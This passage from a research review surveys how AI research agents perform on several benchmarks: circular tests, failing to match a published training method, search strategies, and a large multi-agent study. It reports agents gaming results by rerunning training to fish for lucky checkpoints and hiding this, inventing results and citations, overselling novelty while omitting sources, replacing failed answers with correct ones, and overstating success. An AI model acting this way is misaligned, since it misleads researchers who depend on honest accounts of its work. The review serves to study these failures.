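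Circular tests were common partly because the open-ended tasks supplied a question without a dataset. Agents often simulated the data, and the simulation could have the answer built in. In a run about farmers selling to private buyers or through cooperatives, the agent set the reliability of payment at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, then reported that cooperatives included more farmers. In its own review, the agent wrote that its assumptions had produced the gap. The scored tasks had a related problem. GLM-5.2 had to learn how a simulated system behaves from noisy observations, but it typed in the known equations and got an error of exactly zero.

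### Why early stopping looks rare

Agents gave up early in only 16.1 percent of runs, and GPT-5-mini accounted for 44 of the 129 cases. This seems at odds with the six-day runs and with *ResearchGym*, which lists impatience and poor time management among the recurring failures of an agent based on GPT-5. But the definitions differ. In AutoResearchEval, the category covers giving up at the first sign of difficulty, so an agent that submits a complete but weak paper with hours left might not be counted. A four-hour limit also leaves less time to waste. Fei and colleagues did not compare failures with the remaining budget.

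The judge considered narrow exploration established in 23 percent of runs and raised it with reservations in another 39 percent. The count probably understates this failure also, because if an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, the log contains nothing to compare the first one with. Agents also misallocated effort. One kept improving a result that already beat the published one while its worst result lowered the average.

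### What stronger models seem to improve

Total hits ranged from 1,396 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max, or roughly 14 and 18 per run. The quota may have pushed these totals closer together. Invented results varied far more between models. The judge found them in 3 runs each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Opus 4.8 also had the fewest crashes and invented citations.

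Luck can't explain a gap between 3 and 36, but it could explain much of the variation in the most common failures. If eight agents each had a 77.5 percent chance of drawing an unsupported conclusion in any run, the best and worst would typically differ by about 12 runs out of 100, which is more than the actual gap of 9. The data suggest that stronger models invent less and make fewer technical mistakes, but draw unsupported conclusions and run circular tests about as often as weaker ones.

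Overclaiming may increase with ability. Opus 4.8 had the second-highest rate of overclaiming and was the most likely to design an experiment around a conclusion chosen in advance. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of both. Part of this difference may only reflect how far the runs got, since a weak agent that stops before it has any results has less to exaggerate. A low rate of uncorrected flaws can also be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash left the fewest known flaws uncorrected, but it had one of the highest rates of superficial self-review, so it may have noticed fewer flaws in the first place.

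The judge could see which model it was judging and comes from the same company as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, so it might have favoured them. GLM-5.2, from a different developer, had only 14 more hits than Opus 4.8, which is some reassurance. Prentis AI, where most of the team works, released the tasks, runs and labels, so outsiders can have people or another model relabel a sample.

### A missing loop, and where it is missing

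Fei and colleagues trace most of these failures to the lack of what they call a *metacognitive loop*, in which a researcher compares a claim with the evidence, changes it if it does not hold up, and asks whether the method was sound. The agents performed the individual steps but often did not use the results of one in the next. In many runs, a file in the same directory as the report contradicted it.

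The paper attributes this deficit to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents, but its design can't show that. Separating the model's effect from the scaffold's requires running the same model in several scaffolds. Fei and colleagues write that they did this, but their list of agents shows that each model ran in only one. The common failures did persist across six models in Claude Code, so the cause could be a weakness that all current language models share, or it could lie in Claude Code. The two agents in other scaffolds don't settle the matter because they also used different models. All eight agents had the same time limit, and the same judge labelled every run.

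A better scaffold might also prevent many of these failures, going by how Fei and colleagues explain them. They suggest that a system could reject a report until the agent had dealt with any flaw it had found, and that agents already have the abilities needed to catch unsupported claims. The only failure they consider a clear limit of the model is not thinking of alternatives. They did not test whether a better scaffold would help, and they call the question open.

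*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives better evidence for blaming the model, because its experiments were designed to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. The base model largely determined both performance and behaviour, and the scaffold contributed little. Much as in AutoResearchEval, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered and kept their hypotheses when the data contradicted them. The paper concludes that progress will require better base models rather than more work on scaffolds. The experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because they compared only existing scaffolds, and a different one might do better.

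## Is the hard part having the idea or carrying it out?

A poor result can come from a poor idea, or from a good idea that the agent tested badly. Counting faults in finished runs doesn't show which happened. A more direct test uses a method people have already invented. Some agents are told the method and only have to make it work, while others have to come up with something as good without having seen it.

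Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, tested this question in 2026 with InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that no agent matched the human method, whether or not it knew the method beforehand.

### The method the agents had to match

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the target method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO further trains a language model that can already answer questions, to make it better at problems whose solutions a program can check, such as writing code.

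The paper's baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does the same job with less information. The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely, according to a simple rule:

adjustment = score of this answer − average score of the group

If one of four attempts passes, it gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same adjustment, so if one bad line makes a program fail, its good lines get −0.25 too. If all four attempts fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

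But a failed program usually comes with an explanation of what went wrong. SDPO uses that explanation in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The program that runs the answer returns feedback, for example a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the problem succeeded, that solution serves as the feedback instead.
3. The same model reads the question together with the feedback. It writes nothing new, but goes back over its original answer and calculates how likely each token would have been if it had known the feedback.
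4. Training shifts the model towards these revised probabilities, so that next time it comes closer to them without any feedback.

Each possible token now gets its own adjustment:

adjustment = log (probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

In a made-up example, a token whose probability falls from 60 to 10 percent gets about −1.8, and one that stays at 60 percent gets 0. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The probabilities fell mainly at the few tokens that caused the mistake. Training a model to copy another model's probabilities is called distillation, and here the model is its own teacher.

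On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent accuracy with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO. With SDPO, it reached GRPO's final accuracy using a quarter as many generated answers.

The idea is short and combines two known methods, training models on test results and distillation from a stronger teacher. Making the combination work took more care. Hübotter and colleagues found training noticeably more stable when the teacher changed more slowly than the student, and when they replaced the usual measure of distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities. They also searched for good settings for both SDPO and GRPO.

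Even then, SDPO lost to GRPO in three of ten comparisons on science questions and tool use after five hours of training, including both biology comparisons. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) cautions that the quality of SDPO's guidance depends on how good the model is as its own teacher. An agent could therefore have the right idea, try it once on a task where it does poorly, and reasonably conclude that it doesn't work.

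### Inventing it from scratch

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the same assignment: develop a new training technique that beats a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions took about 24 GPU-hours each, so the budget would cover roughly 125 runs of that size. That is enough for a real search, but testing every idea with several settings and several seeds would use it up quickly.

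InnovationEval is not fully open-ended, because the agents had metrics to improve. What they had to find for themselves was the method. Owen and Bye express the results as a share of the human gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 percent on a generous reading. But its method slowed training considerably, and the share dropped to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that fell outside the task. The stricter comparison seems fairer, since Hübotter and colleagues also compared SDPO with GRPO at equal training time on their science and tool-use tasks. On LiveCodeBench, 15 percent of the gap between the two methods would be about one percentage point. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

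Both agents nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Because of seed noise, keeping the best *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved during training) from these runs can make a useless method look good. The transcripts show that both agents understood this, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its final report, Fable 5 disclosed the reruns briefly and not for every metric, and Sol did not disclose them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much of it was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

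The write-ups also oversold the methods' novelty. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had drawn on in their reasoning. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Code similarly treated a long-standing way of varying the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough, a mistake that gives an agent little reason to keep looking for something new.

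### Agents that already knew the answer

While Epoch AI was finishing its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Both models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch AI ran them on the same task, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Agent | Access to the idea | Outcome |
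|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score of these runs, but short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, abandoned it, and fell short |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Fell short of SDPO |

Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO", rebuilt part of that method, and derived its own technique from it. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other existing method it drew on. Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memory.

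Fable 5.1 also began by implementing SDPO, but abandoned it after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, which contributed little to its score.

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying ideas out remains a bottleneck alongside having them. The best support for this is the run in which the agent had the paper's text, because it didn't need to invent anything. The runs with Astra and Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret. These models are newer, so a better score could come from greater ability as well as from memory of the paper, and a half-remembered paper may lack the details that made the method stable. The assignment also asked for a *new* technique, so an agent that recognised SDPO as published work had a reason to avoid or disguise it, which may explain some of Astra's silence.

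Fable 5.1's failure is more informative about execution. The agent had a working idea and discarded it because its own experiments came out badly. A researcher who knew the method had worked for others would probably suspect a bug or a bad setting first. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents in the six-day runs also dropped promising directions after weak tests.

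Execution, though, includes both writing correct code and deciding what a disappointing number means. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) scores agents separately on choosing a direction, turning that choice into a valid result, and using results in later decisions. The last score includes how much of its best score the agent still has at the end. In these terms, Fable 5.1 chose a good direction and either implemented it badly or misread the evidence. Someone would have to compare its code with a working version to tell which.

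### Other papers with the method removed

A single target could be unusually hard. *ResearchGym*, from February 2026, has five, each a paper that a major conference in 2025 selected for a talk or an award-level distinction. Its developers took each paper's code, deleted the proposed method, and kept the data, baselines and scoring scripts. To check the setup, they put the deleted method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. Each problem the agent faced therefore had a known solution.

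The topics range from helping a robot-control program learn from past experience to splitting materials-science text into tokens. An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times, using one GPU and at most 24 hours. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5 percent. In a run on explaining predictions from time series, it did better than the human solution.

With one success in 15 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 30 percent, if the runs were independent. But the agent also produced valid results, whether good or bad, for only 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks on average. Most sub-tasks only repeat the method on another dataset or in another setting, so leaving so many unfinished is a failure of execution or planning, whatever the quality of the idea. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could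 do occasionally and what they did reliably.

ResearchGym's performance figures are not comparable with InnovationEval's, because ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the human score without subtracting the baseline. With the LiveCodeBench figures above, an agent that submitted plain GRPO would score 84 percent (41.2 ÷ 48.8) on ResearchGym's measure and zero on InnovationEval's.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had tasks that separated inventing from implementing a year before InnovationEval. (Its software environment is separate from the other project called ResearchGym.) The 20 tasks come from 14 papers on language models and cover topics such as filtering training data and designing rewards for reinforcement learning. The agent gets the paper's code without its key idea. A score near 0 corresponds to the baseline and a score near 80 to the paper's own solution, so an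 agent can score higher than the paper.

Each task also has an optional hint. Wu and colleagues switched the hints off for their main evaluation. In their hint experiment, they show the agent the hint directly after the task description, so that it has to replicate a given idea. They report that an experienced researcher who follows the hint can get about 80 percent of the score. This is a useful reference point, which InnovationEval lacks, because an agent that scored well below it would be failing at something a person can do with the same information.

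The main evaluation tested agents running Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. They showed promise on research tasks that mostly needed code, but struggled when the algorithm was fragile, meaning that small mistakes could ruin the result. They were also impatient and managed computing time badly. All four models date from 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but much newer agents also had trouble with SDPO, another fragile algorithm.

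### Who supplies the ideas in practice

Before agents could do much of this work, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. The researchers expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and reports from AI developers broadly fit that expectation.

*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how researchers used agents to help develop an AI system. The agents proposed the chosen option in 55.4 percent of decisions about methods and parameters, but in only 16.9 percent of decisions about goals or scope. Most of their proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already set.

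OpenAI staff gave a similar account of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), researchers in post-training and safety said that people came up with all the main ideas and models helped implement them. But some pre-training researchers said they had developed solutions jointly with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

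These figures show who made the decisions, but they don't fully show who could have made them. People may keep decisions about goals for themselves even when an agent's suggestion is reasonable, and researchers may remember their own contributions better than the agent's.

Implementation is not solved either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. These are internal estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers handed over different work.

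Careful execution can also greatly improve an agent's results without a new idea. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, again without internet access. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques resembled existing ones. Yet Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, which Prime Intellect attributes to better choices of experiment, more careful work and better reading of noisy results. A score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent had new ideas.

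### How much one target can show

InnovationEval shows that these agents, with a large budget and a clear score, did not invent an equivalent of SDPO, and that giving them the idea did not close the gap. It doesn't show how often agents would succeed on other problems, because methods differ in where the difficulty lies. With a method that is hard to think of but easy to code, agents might have failed at first and succeeded once they saw the paper. *MLS-Bench* is broader, with 140 tasks in 12 areas, and requires an improvement to hold up in other settings and at other scales.

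Epoch AI also picked a successful project as the target, a published method with a clear gain. Nobody gave a group of human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours to see how many would find something comparable, and most might not. So the agents fell short of a good paper, which is a higher standard than the average project by a competent researcher.

Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research. If those limits affected InnovationEval, both Fable 5 runs understate what the underlying model could do. Fable 5 performed strongly in Prime Intellect's competition, which suggests that the limits don't block all work of this kind, but they could still have affected its ability to design a training method.

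Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test. It will need fresh targets to keep testing invention, because two new models already seemed to know the SDPO paper within about eight months of its publication.

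## How well do agents choose their next experiment?

After every result, a researcher has to decide whether to spend compute on improving the current approach (*refinement*) or trying a different one (*exploration*). Refinement tends to bring small, fairly safe gains. Exploration fails more often, but an agent that never explores gets stuck once its approach reaches its limit. The near-identical training runs in InnovationEval were an extreme case of refinement.

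### How agents search

The simplest strategy is *greedy hill-climbing*. The agent changes the code, measures the score, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, works this way. The strategy wastes little time, but it discards any change that worsens the score at first, even if that change would lead to a better score later.

An agent can also make several attempts in parallel. The first version of the AI Scientist wrote a batch of ideas at the start and carried out each one separately. A bad idea then can't affect the others, but the agent can't use what it learns from one attempt in the next.

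*Tree search* combines the two. Each node of the tree is a complete program. The agent drafts a few different programs, debugs the ones that crash, and improves the ones that work, adding a node for each change. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent building a detector for toxic comments. Its first program crashed after 31 seconds because of a setting that the underlying language model did not support. The agent removed the setting, the program ran for two hours and scored 0.993 out of 1, and the agent started planning an improvement.

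The agent also needs a rule for choosing which node to work on next. A greedy rule always picks the best one so far. *Monte Carlo tree search* adds a bonus for branches that the agent has rarely tried:

priority = average score of the branch + C × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of tries so far, n is the number spent on this branch, and C sets how much the agent values exploration. Suppose C is 0.1, one branch averages 0.80 after 20 tries, and another averages 0.75 after 2. Their priorities are 0.84 and 0.87, so the agent picks the branch with the lower average because it has tried that branch less.

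*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports that existing agents mostly follow a single line of work and have trouble keeping several going at once.

### Why variety matters

A simple model shows how much an agent loses when its attempts resemble each other. Suppose it makes k attempts and keeps the best. The results follow a normal distribution with spread (standard deviation) s, and any two of them have correlation r. Each result is then a sum of three parts:

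result = average + s × √r × shared luck + s × √(1−r) × own luck

Shared luck is the same for all k attempts, for example whether the kind of solution the agent favours happens to suit the problem. Own luck differs from attempt to attempt. Both are standard normal draws, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. Shared luck moves all the attempts up or down together, so choosing the best one gains nothing from it. The gain comes only from the last part:

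expected best = average + s × √(1−r) × c

c is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws, about 1.77 for 16 attempts. If the attempts are independent (r = 0), the best of 16 is 1.77s above the average. If r = 0.75, then √(1−r) is 0.5 and the best is 0.88s above the average.

| Correlation between attempts | Gain from the best of 16 | Independent attempts that give about the same gain |
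|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77s | 16 |
| 0.25 | 1.53s | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.25s | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.88s | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.56s | 2 |

Extra attempts help little when they are similar to one another. If the correlation between attempts is 0.75, an agent would need roughly 3,000 of them to match 16 independent ones.

The model assumes that all attempts have the same average and spread, and that every pair is equally correlated. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing from one attempt that it could use in the next, and that it can tell which result is really the best. The last assumption often fails in machine learning because of seed noise. Variety may also lower the average, since an agent that has to avoid its first choice will sometimes pick a worse approach. In the example, 16 independent attempts are still better than 16 similar ones if the variety lowers the average by less than 0.88s.

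### How similar agents' ideas are

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares ideas from AI agents with papers by human researchers in the same areas. It measures breadth, or how far apart the ideas in a collection lie. The agents' ideas had a breadth of 0.554, 7.5 percent lower than the human papers' 0.599. It's hard to say how much this gap matters for research, and the comparison is between raw ideas and finished papers.

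When the comparison mixed sources, ideas from different language models had a breadth of 0.570, and ideas from different scaffolds had a breadth of 0.572. Using several models or scaffolds therefore closed only a little over a third of the gap with human papers, which suggests that different agents share many of the same preferences.

Better models may not fix this. According to *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, stronger models produce better individual ideas, but each additional idea adds less variety. In the model above, the average and r both increase, so a stronger model can do better on a single attempt but gain less from repeated attempts.

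### Does variety improve results?

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested this on MLE-bench, the collection of Kaggle competitions. They gathered 11,000 runs by agents based on six language models, which took 264,000 GPU-hours. For each agent, they looked at the first few programs it planned to write for each task, five at most, and noted what kind of machine learning model each would train. They then calculated the *entropy* of these choices:

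entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of plans that use a given kind of model. An agent that always picks the same kind has an entropy of 0, and one that uses four kinds equally often has an entropy of 2.

Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals (correlation 0.57). But the agents fell into two groups, and those with stronger language models had both higher entropy and more medals, so they may have won for other reasons, such as writing better code.

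The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions, ten times each. The normal prompts listed what the agent had already drafted and asked for varied ideas at different levels of complexity. The altered prompts included the same list but asked for ideas similar to those on it. This made the drafts less varied, as intended, and the share of tasks in which the agent's first five programs used at most two kinds of model rose from 40 to 70 percent.

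| Search rule | Medal rate with normal prompts | Medal rate when asked for similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree search | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |

About half of the drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form, where the agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The agents with normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other programs to fall back on. This is an example of the shared luck in the formula, because attempts that all depend on the same difficult code fail together.

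So in this experiment variety mainly protected the agents against their own coding failures. Without the two competitions, the remaining drop is about 4 points on 220 attempts per group, and luck could account for much of that. The experiment also tested only whether less variety than usual hurts, not whether more would help. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect coding failures to become less of a problem as models improve, and suspect that variety will then matter more as a way of finding better ideas. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with a current model, since DeepSeek R1 dates from early 2025.

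In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from breadth. They compared six search strategies on 18 machine learning problems, such as making a classifier fairer or teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones. All six used the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and limit of 100 experiments. Each strategy ran three times on each problem, for 324 runs. The score is the improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the metric's full range.

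Greedy Autoresearch scored 0.192, and the AI Scientist-v2, which uses an elaborate tree search, scored 0.193. The agent that used Monte Carlo tree search tied for last at 0.132. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its score (0.01). Agents that moved far from the starting code or concentrated on a few directions did only very slightly better.

Those correlations pool problems of very different difficulty. Every strategy scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on a problem about making a model forget certain data, while none exceeded 0.06 on one about training with privacy guarantees. Differences this large could easily hide a moderate effect of variety within each problem. An earlier paper under the same name, *FML-bench* (2025), found that more varied agents tended to do better when they used the same language model. But it compared Claude Code, the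 AI Scientist and AIDE (a tree-search agent), which differ in much more than the variety of their ideas.

Zou and colleagues attribute the tie to differences between problems in how often small changes help. A greedy agent improves quickly when many small changes help but stalls when almost none do, and an agent pursuing several lines of work is then more likely to make progress. When the researchers divided the problems by how often small changes helped, Autoresearch came first of seven agents where gains were common and sixth where they were rare.

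The seventh agent was Zou and colleagues' own AdaptiveSearch, which searches greedily at first, then branches out from its best earlier versions once its score stops rising. It scored 0.208, the highest of all. The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The run-to-run variation they report gives the AI Scientist-v2's average alone an uncertainty of about 0.013, nearly as large as AdaptiveSearch's lead of 0.015. They also designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents did on the same 18 problems.

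### Choosing an experiment and reading its result

An agent can pick a good experiment and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* shows how much this matters. In its competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, agents based on 18 models made 153 runs, each with eight GPUs and some lasting more than a week. To claim a record, an agent had to train the small model on eight fixed seeds, and the average result had to meet a slightly stricter target than the official one, so that luck alone would succeed only about once in a thousand tries.

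Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the weaker ones dropped a whole family of ideas after a bad result on one seed, and treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs. The weaker models also discarded gains too small to set a record alone, though several combined might have set one.

The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran all eight only when success looked likely. They also retried old failures, because a change that does nothing in one training recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the personas agent dropped two of its three planned methods without testing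 them.

Some agents also found a way to compare recipes that takes less compute. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the result much less than changing the seed does. The result still changes slightly because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, but two recipes are easier to tell apart when tested on the same seed. This had been deliberately left out of the instructions.

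Agents can also choose well by avoiding a training run. When a promising optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights) failed badly, Kimi K3 reproduced the failure on a tiny artificial problem, then found and fixed the bug. The repaired optimiser was still clearly worse than the baseline, so the agent dropped it. Finding out why the optimiser had failed made this decision much safer than rejecting the idea right after the crash.

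Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closes 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Opus 5 reached 2,920 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,042. But Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's lasted 2.9. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps and Opus 5 at 3,045. That 35-step difference is too small to rank them, since two runs by the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart. Sol was well behind both at 3,160.

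Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the best. If runs by the same model differ by 54 steps on average, their spread is about 48 steps, and by the formula above the best of three is about 40 steps ahead of an average run. Since most models got the same advantage, this selection distorts the ranking less than it distorts the individual scores.

### What agents do with 24 hours

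Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, measures how agents use a full day. It has 29 tasks, such as making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. An agent can submit as often as it likes, and after each submission it learns its score on a validation set. A hidden test set determines the real score, which averages the agent's result over the whole day:

score = sum of (reward × hours the agent held it) ÷ 24

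An agent that holds a reward of 0.2 for 6 hours and 0.5 for the remaining 18 scores 0.425. If it finds the same improvement only after 18 hours, it scores 0.275. An agent therefore loses points for every hour it spends exploring ideas that have not yet raised its reward.

GPT-6 Astra had the higher reward for about the first three hours, then Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. By hour 22, Fable 5.1 also narrowly led on the time-averaged score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was still improving in the second half of the day in 79 percent of its runs, and a shorter test would have missed much of these later changes.

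Bespoke Labs also used a language model to classify 200 rounds of work per agent. Rounds in which the agent only tuned the settings of an existing method, without a new method or an important fix, made up 55.5 percent of the total for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0 percent for Fable 5.1. Part of the difference arises because the Claude models sometimes compared several variants on their own machine before submitting one, so that tuning didn't show up as separate rounds, while Sol submitted very often. Across models, the number of submissions was only weakly related to the score (a correlation of −0.26), so submitting more often doesn't seem to help much.

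In another experiment, Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to an agent limited to 200 turns.

| Agent | 200 turns, no hint | 200 turns with the hint | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.441 | 0.547 | 0.592 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.403 | 0.447 | 0.449 |

A one-sentence hint gave Opus 5 about 70 percent of the gain from a full run, and Muse Spark nearly all of it. On these tasks, agents spent much of the long run finding out what to try. In InnovationEval, by contrast, even the text of the SDPO paper was not enough for Fable 5. However, the hints described things that agents had already managed to do.

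### Improving the wrong thing

A run from AutoResearchEval shows how an agent can identify the right priority and then ignore it. The agent had six sub-problems in which it had to work out hidden physical quantities from observations. Its score was the average improvement over a published reference method, so a positive number meant that it had beaten the reference. After four attempts, Fei and colleagues report, the six scores were:

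+0.93, +0.50, −2.38, +0.50, +0.38, −12.1

The average was −2.03, almost entirely because of the last problem, which concerned fluid seeping through a porous material. The agent noted in its log that this problem was the dominant one. After one more failed attempt, it concluded that there was too little data to do better and moved on. It then raised its score on a problem it had already won from +0.38 to +0.79, which lifted the average to −1.96. Two further attempts changed nothing.

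| Change after the fourth attempt | Resulting average |
|---|---|
| None | −2.03 |
| Raise the won problem from +0.38 to +0.79 (the agent's choice) | −1.96 |
| Raise the worst problem from −12.1 to −8.5 | −1.43 |
| Halve the worst problem's deficit, to −6.05 | −1.02 |
| Match the reference on the worst problem | −0.01 |

The improvement in the third row is the same size as one the agent had already made, when it raised its score on the same problem from −15.7 to −12.1. Reducing the deficit by 3.4 percent would have matched the agent's entire gain.

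The agent could still have been right to move on if it had almost no chance of improving its worst problem. Halving the deficit there would have added 1.01 to the average, while improving the problem it had already won added 0.07. Even if the smaller gain was certain, trying for the larger one had a higher expected gain unless its chance of success was below about 7 percent. One failed attempt is weak evidence for a chance that low, especially as the agent had already raised its score on the worst problem from −56.5 to −12.1 in two steps.

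The agent also made a simpler mistake. It logged that it had beaten the reference on five of the six problems, but one of those five scored −2.38, below the reference. Raising that score to the reference would have added 0.40 to the average, about six times what the agent gained. The task had an explicit score, so the agent could have calculated all of this.

### What 936 agents chose to study

In the experiments so far, the agents were given a goal. Agents had much more freedom in *A Society of AI Scientists*, published in November 2026 by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, and more than 40 co-authors. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, shared them on a common server and reviewed each other's work. People chose the broad topics and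 provided the computers, and the agents chose the hypotheses and designed the experiments. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

The agents mostly studied small variations on existing work. Times Higher Education quotes the co-authors as writing that without human direction the agents "clustered around small open-weight models and incremental benchmark variants". Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. The agents favored small ones partly because of the budget, since a modest machine can train only small models.

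The clearest comparison with people is in continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), which was the agents' largest topic. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from major conferences. They found that 89 percent of the human papers (90 percent according to Maier) introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agent studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest baseline in 76 percent of the human papers and 11 percent of the agent studies. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agent had built.

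This comparison disadvantages the agents, because major conferences select for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies for it. In a second comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 ordinary human preprints without knowing which was which. The human preprints led on novelty by only 0.39 points out of 10. This may understate the gap, because the raters saw only the text and language models may have trouble recognising new ideas. The true gap is probably between the two results, both of which favour the human researchers.

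In controlled trials, agents working in groups converged on an early leader instead of exploring when they could see each other's scores. Sharing scores raised r in the formula. The groups might have done better if the agents had worked separately for longer before comparing results.

Many agents also gave up on ideas too easily. In 68 percent of the 552 studies that found no significant effect, the agent took this as proof that there was none. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so an agent that makes this mistake will abandon ideas that deserve a larger test.

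Some of the results that guided these choices were wrong, and reviewers often found out only by running the code. At a journal founded by one laboratory's agents, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. These figures count criticisms, and a single study could receive several, so they don't measure the share of studies that were wrong.

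Referees who read only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness. When the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

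## Why do agents stop early and claim success?

Research agents often end a run long before they have to, and they often report that a task is finished when it isn't. An agent can stop early and say so, which wastes part of the budget but misleads nobody. It can also do a smaller task than the one it received without saying so, or report work it never did. These faults can occur separately and may have different causes.

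### Stopping with budget left

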